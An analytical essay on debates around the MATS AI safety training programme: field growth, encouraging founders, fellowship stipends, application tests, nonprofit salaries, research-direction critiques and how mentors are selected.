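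Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that people don't simply leave when the field filters them out. He said they feel that the field owes them something, learn to imitate whatever it selects for, and sometimes organise to lower its standards. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure from rejected applicants at MATS, but that it might come with time or appear only across the whole field. Habryka thought MATS was already failing to see a decline in its own scholars.

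Another commenter compared the problem to "Eternal September", the early internet's name for the moment when new users began arriving too fast for the old ones to teach them the customs. If nobody leaves, a field growing by 25% a year has 20% of its members in their first year, while a field that doubles every year has 50%. This is a better argument than the general worry about quality because it gives a reason to prefer steady growth over a sudden burst, even if the field ends up the same size. Kidd's proposed filters don't solve this problem, because filtering takes up the time of experienced people, and crowded local groups may give beginners worse company before they reach a selective programme.

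### The case for founders

If there are too few jobs, a programme can train fewer people or somebody can create more places to work. Kidd prefers the second option and argues for it most fully in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He wrote the essay with help from ChatGPT and said it contains many hot takes with less support than he would like.

Kidd wants the field to grow between 10-fold and 100-fold in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At the current 25%, it would grow only about sixfold. He argues that hiring people one at a time won't be enough to reach the target, because each hire adds one person while a founder creates places for many.

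Kidd gives several reasons why there are too few founders. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and averse to risk, which makes them less likely to start companies. The field also gives researchers more status than founders, and often better pay and better access to offices and advisers. He also blames an influential 2022 memo against mass movement building for making rapid growth seem unwise. Meanwhile, he says, frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year without worrying about dilution. OpenAI grew more slowly than that, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or roughly 1.8-fold a year, but still far faster than the AI safety field.

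Kidd suggests that podcasts interview more founders, careers advisers treat founding as a normal path, and funders publish examples of organisations they want to exist. He says he did little to encourage the MATS alumni who became founders beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting anyone interested to speak to him. He doesn't claim credit for them, since most were probably already interested in founding organisations.

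Habryka agreed that more people should found organisations but thought scaling was the wrong reason. Anthropic, DeepMind and FAR can already take on many people, so anyone who only wants a bigger field could help them hire. He expected most of the results to be bad, which was why he objected to growth as a goal in itself. A new organisation is valuable when its founder understands the problem and sees something others have missed. An ordinary start-up soon learns from its customers whether it is useful, but a safety organisation can keep its funding for years without helping. Habryka feared that young founders would drift into selling AI companies training environments that are only vaguely related to safety.

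Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research organisation or training programme than by joining Anthropic. He knew of only two start-ups from the safety community that sold such environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Kidd's count is therefore weak evidence of what founders who start now will do.

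A related complaint was that Kidd's advice would produce a fifth company doing the same tests on AI models, because incubators and investors favour ideas they already recognise. Kidd was happy with that, since he counted only three or four decent-sized safety organisations that evaluate AI models and thought others had plenty of room to specialise in biological weapons, hacking or manipulation. His answer is reasonable if the existing kinds of work are good and there is too little of them, but not if, as Habryka thinks, much of that work makes little difference.

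Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher and MATS mentor, was excited about having more good founders but didn't want to encourage junior people to try, because founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to and little feedback when they are wrong. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations, but thought people could learn on the job in field-building, advocacy or product development. Another commenter doubted this, because someone who doesn't understand a field would struggle to build it.

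A commenter, Cleo, argued that founders in AI safety should be averse to risk, which is nearly the opposite of what Kidd wants. An investor in ordinary start-ups can't lose more than the money invested. If nine companies lose 1 each and the tenth gains 100, the investor is 91 ahead, so backing bold people is profitable. In AI safety, an organisation can do as much harm as good. If one organisation in ten does 100 units of good, another does 100 units of harm and the other eight lose 1 each, the total is a loss of 8. Cleo added that when many people can each act alone, the most optimistic will go ahead even if everyone else can see that the idea is bad.

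Kidd replied that the field should at least do more for the few competent founders it has, even if they ought to be cautious. He also thought most safety start-ups would struggle to do much damage, because the whole economy is already pushing AI forward and one small company adds little to that push. The exceptions he named were a new frontier AI company, a toxic advocacy group, and perhaps Mechanize and Calaveras. He is probably right about the typical start-up, but Cleo's argument is about the rare organisation that matters enormously. When Habryka listed the central examples of founders in AI safety, he began with the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, none of which is on Kidd's list of successes.

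## Whom to select and what to pay them

MATS has cut its stipends, although employers that can't find enough good people usually raise pay. In late 2024, Kidd posted a chart of hourly stipends at AI safety fellowships, which averaged $26. Below it, he explained that MATS had gone from $50 to $40 an hour before the summer 2023 programme so that it could support more scholars. It went down to $30 before the next winter's programme, after surveying alumni and concluding that 85% would accept that rate.

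The survey only weakly supports the second cut. Alumni already knew what MATS had done for their careers, and they gave up nothing by accepting a hypothetical lower rate. People who would have seen $30 an hour and not applied weren't in the survey. If the other 15% had the best alternatives, MATS could keep most of a cohort and still lose its strongest members.

Readers pointed out that the chart ignores housing and travel, which some programmes cover, and that people may work longer hours on a short programme. The table converts some of the stipends to hourly rates, assuming a 40-hour week and Kidd's exchange rate of $1.292 to the pound. The last row uses a weekly figure from the grants website Granted AI (*Anthropic AI Safety Fellows 2026 Compute Stipend*).

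| Programme | Stipend | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI (Berkeley) internship, remote | $3,500 a month | $20 |
| LASR Labs (London) | £11,000 for 13 weeks | $27 |
| CHAI internship, in person | $5,000 a month | $29 |
| MATS, from winter 2023–24 | hourly | $30 |
| Anthropic's fellows programme, 2026 | £2,310 a week | $75 |

In summer 2025 MATS offered $12,000, enough for ten full-time weeks at $30 an hour.

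### The exchange with John Wentworth

Wentworth, who had reported the funding shortage of 2023, reacted to the chart with "WOW that is not an efficient market." Kidd first thought Wentworth was asking why the programmes paid such different amounts. He replied that governance fellowships can pay less because governance jobs pay less than machine learning jobs. MATS had to pay more than a PhD does because it wanted top computer science PhD students. Kidd thought PIBBSS, the more speculative programme he had given $25,000, paid unusually little because it was short of funds.

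Wentworth had meant something ruder, which was that he thought pay and the competence of the typical participant were, if anything, negatively correlated. He thought Google's bar for interns was lower than any technical programme's bar for fellows, and that PIBBSS seemed to have the most competent people, though he didn't know every programme. When Kidd asked how he measured this, Wentworth said he went mainly by how smart people seemed when he talked to them or watched them present. PIBBSS fellows also tended to be older and to have done more research.

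Kidd pointed out that PIBBSS had 12 fellows in its last cohort and MATS had 90. The median MATS scholar in summer 2024 was 27, but the 12 oldest had a median age of 35. Twelve scholars had finished a PhD and 11 were working on one. These figures show that MATS trains a fair number of experienced people, which a funder might care about. They don't address Wentworth's point about the typical participant, because any group of 90 will look older if you count only its 12 oldest members.

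Wentworth then suggested that MATS ends up with more "relatively-mid researchers" because it supports a lot of work on overseeing, controlling and testing AI models, though he added that this wasn't necessarily bad. In his view, people crowd into this work because it is easier than research on the foundations of the subject, and stronger people are drawn to the harder problems.

Kidd listed four claims he disagreed with, while allowing that he might be misrepresenting Wentworth:

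- Skill is the same thing in every research area.
- The best work on oversight, control and testing is strictly easier than the best work on foundations.
- Such work attracts more money and interest mainly because people lack the skill for anything harder, rather than because they see the problem differently or find the work easier to define.
- MATS has mediocre researchers compared with other programmes.

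The first disagreement matters most, because it also casts doubt on Wentworth's way of measuring competence. He works on theory and presumably recognises ability most easily in people who reason well about theory, so a very good experimenter might not impress him in conversation.

### What the test scores show

As a quick check, Wentworth suggested looking at applicants' scores on the SAT and GRE, the standardised tests for American universities and graduate schools. He thought MATS probably already had these scores. Top scores on these tests are not very hard to get, so if most scholars fell well short of them, MATS probably wasn't recruiting the best people. Comparing scores between research areas would also test his idea about where the stronger people go.

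Kidd replied that MATS didn't collect those scores but did use the CodeSignal programming test and a general aptitude test developed with a company called SparkWave. Many applicants had received the maximum score on both. Daniel Tan, another commenter, said he would be surprised if most people in the latest cohort hadn't received the maximum on the aptitude test. He also thought it was more like an SAT than a measure of the skills needed for safety research.

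This is some evidence that MATS isn't full of weak candidates, but it can't show that MATS gets the strongest ones. If one person in 50 can get the maximum score on a test, the test can't distinguish someone at that level from someone who is one in 10,000. The scores also can't show which research area has the stronger researchers if most people in every area get the maximum.

MATS has since checked whether its tests predict how well fellows do. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in the eighth cohort, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher CodeSignal score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 77% of the time. But the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. MATS found the same pattern in three cohorts.

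Part of the explanation may be that mentors only rate people who got in. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players are best, although it helps a great deal in becoming one. The result therefore doesn't show that MATS should drop the test, but it weakens one of Kidd's arguments in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, where he cites rising CodeSignal scores, along with mentor ratings and job placements, as signs that scholars are getting better.

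The rest of the application predicts performance only a little better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an analyst compared mentors' ratings with everything measurable in three cohorts' applications. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis included fewer than 70 fellows per cohort, and a model with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a group that small. The analyst concluded that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

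### Low pay as a test of commitment

Kidd also thought it was a mistake to compare fellowships with Google internships. AI safety programmes are nonprofits and generally try to deter people who mainly want money. He called it good mechanism design to pay less than a technology internship, even when the technical bar is higher, because giving up salary is a "costly signal" of shared values. People who don't care about safety shouldn't find the sacrifice worthwhile.

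But some purely ambitious people might accept $30 an hour for a summer, because a fellowship lasts only a few months and can lead to a well-paid job at an AI company. Other fellows would have spent the summer studying unpaid, so the stipend increases their income. When MATS asked its summer 2023 scholars what they might have done otherwise, and let them choose more than one answer, only 41% mentioned working at a technology company, while 46% mentioned studying independently and 50% independent research.

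Low pay also selects for people who can afford it. Someone with savings and no dependants gives up little, while an equally committed person with children and a mortgage may have to say no. An engineer earning $180,000 a year would lose about $35,000 in salary over ten weeks and get $12,000 from MATS, and might not have a job to go back to. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* similarly argues that fellowships designed for beginners fail people in mid-career. Using low pay to test motivation therefore risks turning away experienced people when the field's employers say they lack senior staff.

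Anthropic pays its fellows a higher stipend than MATS does, so comparing the two groups could test Kidd's argument. If he is right, Anthropic's fellows should be less committed to safety and more likely to leave for other work later. The comparison would have to allow for differences in whom the two programmes admit, but it would still provide some evidence.

Kidd's original reason for cutting the stipend, to support more scholars, is much easier to defend. A budget that pays 60 people $50 an hour can pay 100 people $30. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the extra 40 contribute and who stops applying.

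### What nonprofits pay their staff

People who go on to permanent jobs in the field can earn much more. On 1 June 2025 Kidd posted pay data from 2019 to 2023 for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations, which he had gathered while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. The figures come from Form 990, the annual tax return on which American nonprofits must report what they pay their officers, directors, trustees and certain highly paid employees. Kidd found them in a database run by the news organisation ProPublica.

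The most common salary in 2023 was about $178,000, or roughly $86 an hour. That is nearly three times the MATS stipend, but the salary is for established staff and the stipend is for people who are still training.

The data leave out many people who earned less than $100,000. Kidd didn't think this affected the yearly medians much, because the salaries seemed to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a single peak and a long tail of high earners. If the peak is at $178,000, few people should earn less than $100,000. This argument would be good if the returns listed everyone above the threshold, but they list senior people and certain others. The peak therefore describes the better-paid staff and is weak evidence of how many junior employees are missing. The figures are more useful for comparing directors' pay than for estimating what a typical employee earns.

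Kidd left out OpenAI's nonprofit, which he didn't consider an AI safety nonprofit, and included Open Philanthropy, although its best-paid staff probably worked for a separate company that didn't appear in the data.

Kidd found that organisations of similar size paid quite different amounts for equivalent jobs, and gave Redwood Research and FAR as an example. He suspected that the main reason was how much funding each had, and that inconsistent pay policies might also play a part, but he did not test either explanation. He said he was sharing the data to encourage fair pay. MATS had also compared its own salaries with commercial market data, and he described them as "quite fair and reasonably competitive".

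### Whether training steers people towards easy problems

Wentworth developed his complaint about easy work in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compared the field to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most AI safety researchers work on problems they can make progress on rather than the ones that will decide whether humanity survives.

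Wentworth imagined two graduates, Alice and Bob, who both join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge them. He produces some small results and feels that he is making progress. Funders keep paying him because they can see those results, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes AI safer. Wentworth argued that when this happens across a whole field, most people end up on the easier problems, whether or not those problems matter.

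Kidd thought Wentworth was massively overconfident about both research directions. Physicists can sometimes prove that a whole class of solutions is impossible, but nobody has done that here, and a partial or messy solution might still work. People may also conclude that trial and error has failed when they have only stopped at the first obstacle, as Alice perhaps did. But Kidd agreed that the field needs new ideas as well as tests of existing ones, and he wanted more people to learn how to propose a solution in theory and then look for ways to break it.

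He admitted that he was responding to the examples rather than the argument. The argument still holds, because funders can reward visible results whether or not Bob's research is useful. When MATS surveyed its winter 2023–24 scholars at the end of the programme, more than 60% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to grind out papers for too long. The commenter was much happier after stopping, and would have stopped sooner if short-term grants hadn't required visible progress.

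Wentworth mostly blamed recruitment. He wrote that university effective altruism clubs had been the main way into the field and attracted fairly ordinary science and engineering students. He thought solving the hard problems took roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc.

Kidd had the better evidence on this point, at least about MATS, which was not full of undergraduates. Only about 20% of scholars in the previous four programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest round, personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants, followed by posts on X, introductory courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Student groups came sixth, though some of the other applicants may have joined one years earlier and heard about MATS from a friend they met there.

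Wentworth could have made a stronger argument by citing MATS's scoring system. In summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score for empirical projects. MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects they had chosen. A physicist with full marks for research skills could therefore lose 20 points out of 100 because their experience was in physics. That is reasonable if mentors need someone who can start immediately, but it works against the people Wentworth most wants to recruit. The formula doesn't cover the theory track, which may suit them better.

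### The physicist who asked for advice

A physics PhD student replied to Wentworth's essay asking how to contribute. The student's only idea was to apply to MATS, but to the student that seemed likely to lead to working on easy problems instead of important ones. Kidd answered that someone who doesn't know what to do could try a project that several experts consider worthwhile, learn one subfield well and pick up a dozen others from their peers. He said many MATS scholars had done this and he was glad.

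Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favours theoretical work on alignment, disagreed. He thought MATS would use up motivation that the student could have put into real research, and surround them with people who would steer them towards fashionable topics even after the programme ended. He expected the student would soon be applying for the extension and writing a proposal to the Long-Term Future Fund. He would rather give such a person $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. In comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, he had already argued for moving a lot of money from existing research to promising newcomers who wanted to work on the core problems independently.

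Kidd still thought good mentors and critical peers were extremely valuable to a new researcher, but he conceded the point about grants. He wrote that scholars shouldn't feel pushed to write competitive applications so early, and that there should be longer-term funding without conditions so that some of them could explore for one or two years. He said he was working on something like this. When he later appealed for donations, he listed a one-to-two-year residency among MATS's plans.

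A longer residency would remove the six-month deadlines, but someone would still have to choose the residents. Another commenter observed that it is hard to decide whom to fund if good work shows no results for years. Benson-Tilsen's $30,000 has the same problem, because after a year a funder may not be able to tell a person on the way to a breakthrough from one who is stuck.

Kidd's grant to PIBBSS was a small bet on this kind of research. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that about half of the technical research at MATS was basic and half applied, and that he considered this mix the better strategy. But he thought basic research might be critical if AI systems can't take over much of the alignment work, or if there is more time than he expects. James Lucassen, who discussed the grant with him, thought people should put off slow projects until they knew they had the time. The argument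 for basic research that Lucassen found most persuasive was that human experts in the theory could check theoretical work done by AI, though he wondered how far ahead the AI could get before they could no longer follow it.

### Who chooses the mentors

Whether MATS supports more of this work depends largely on its mentors. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve outside advisers rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7, and picked some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Six of the advisers worked on control or on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and only one worked on the foundations of agency. Even so, the track that included this theoretical work supplied 17% of the applicants and 16% of the accepted mentors,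 so the ratings don't seem to have excluded it.

MATS described the advisers' fields and the kinds of organisation they worked for, but didn't name them. Oliver Habryka replied that such statistics gave readers little reason to trust the process, and that names would make particular people accountable. Kidd said MATS had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. He compared the system to anonymous peer review, in which reviewers can be honest without fear of reprisals. In his comparison, MATS and its main funders are the editors, who answer for the integrity of the process. He was open to publishing the names without the ratings if the advisers agreed.

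Habryka suggested letting each adviser choose whether to be named, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its grant recommenders. He also said that anonymous peer review is a recent invention and, in his opinion, not a very successful one. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, including Marius Hobbhahn, Buck Shlegeris and Neel Nanda, and said the other two had asked to stay anonymous. It also said it ignored advisers' ratings of themselves.

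Readers can now look for shared employers or research interests, but since the individual ratings are still private, they can't tell whether advisers favoured their colleagues. As Kidd feared, naming the advisers also means that a rejected mentor in a small subfield could probably guess who had marked them down, since most applicants had only three to five ratings, mainly from people in their own area.
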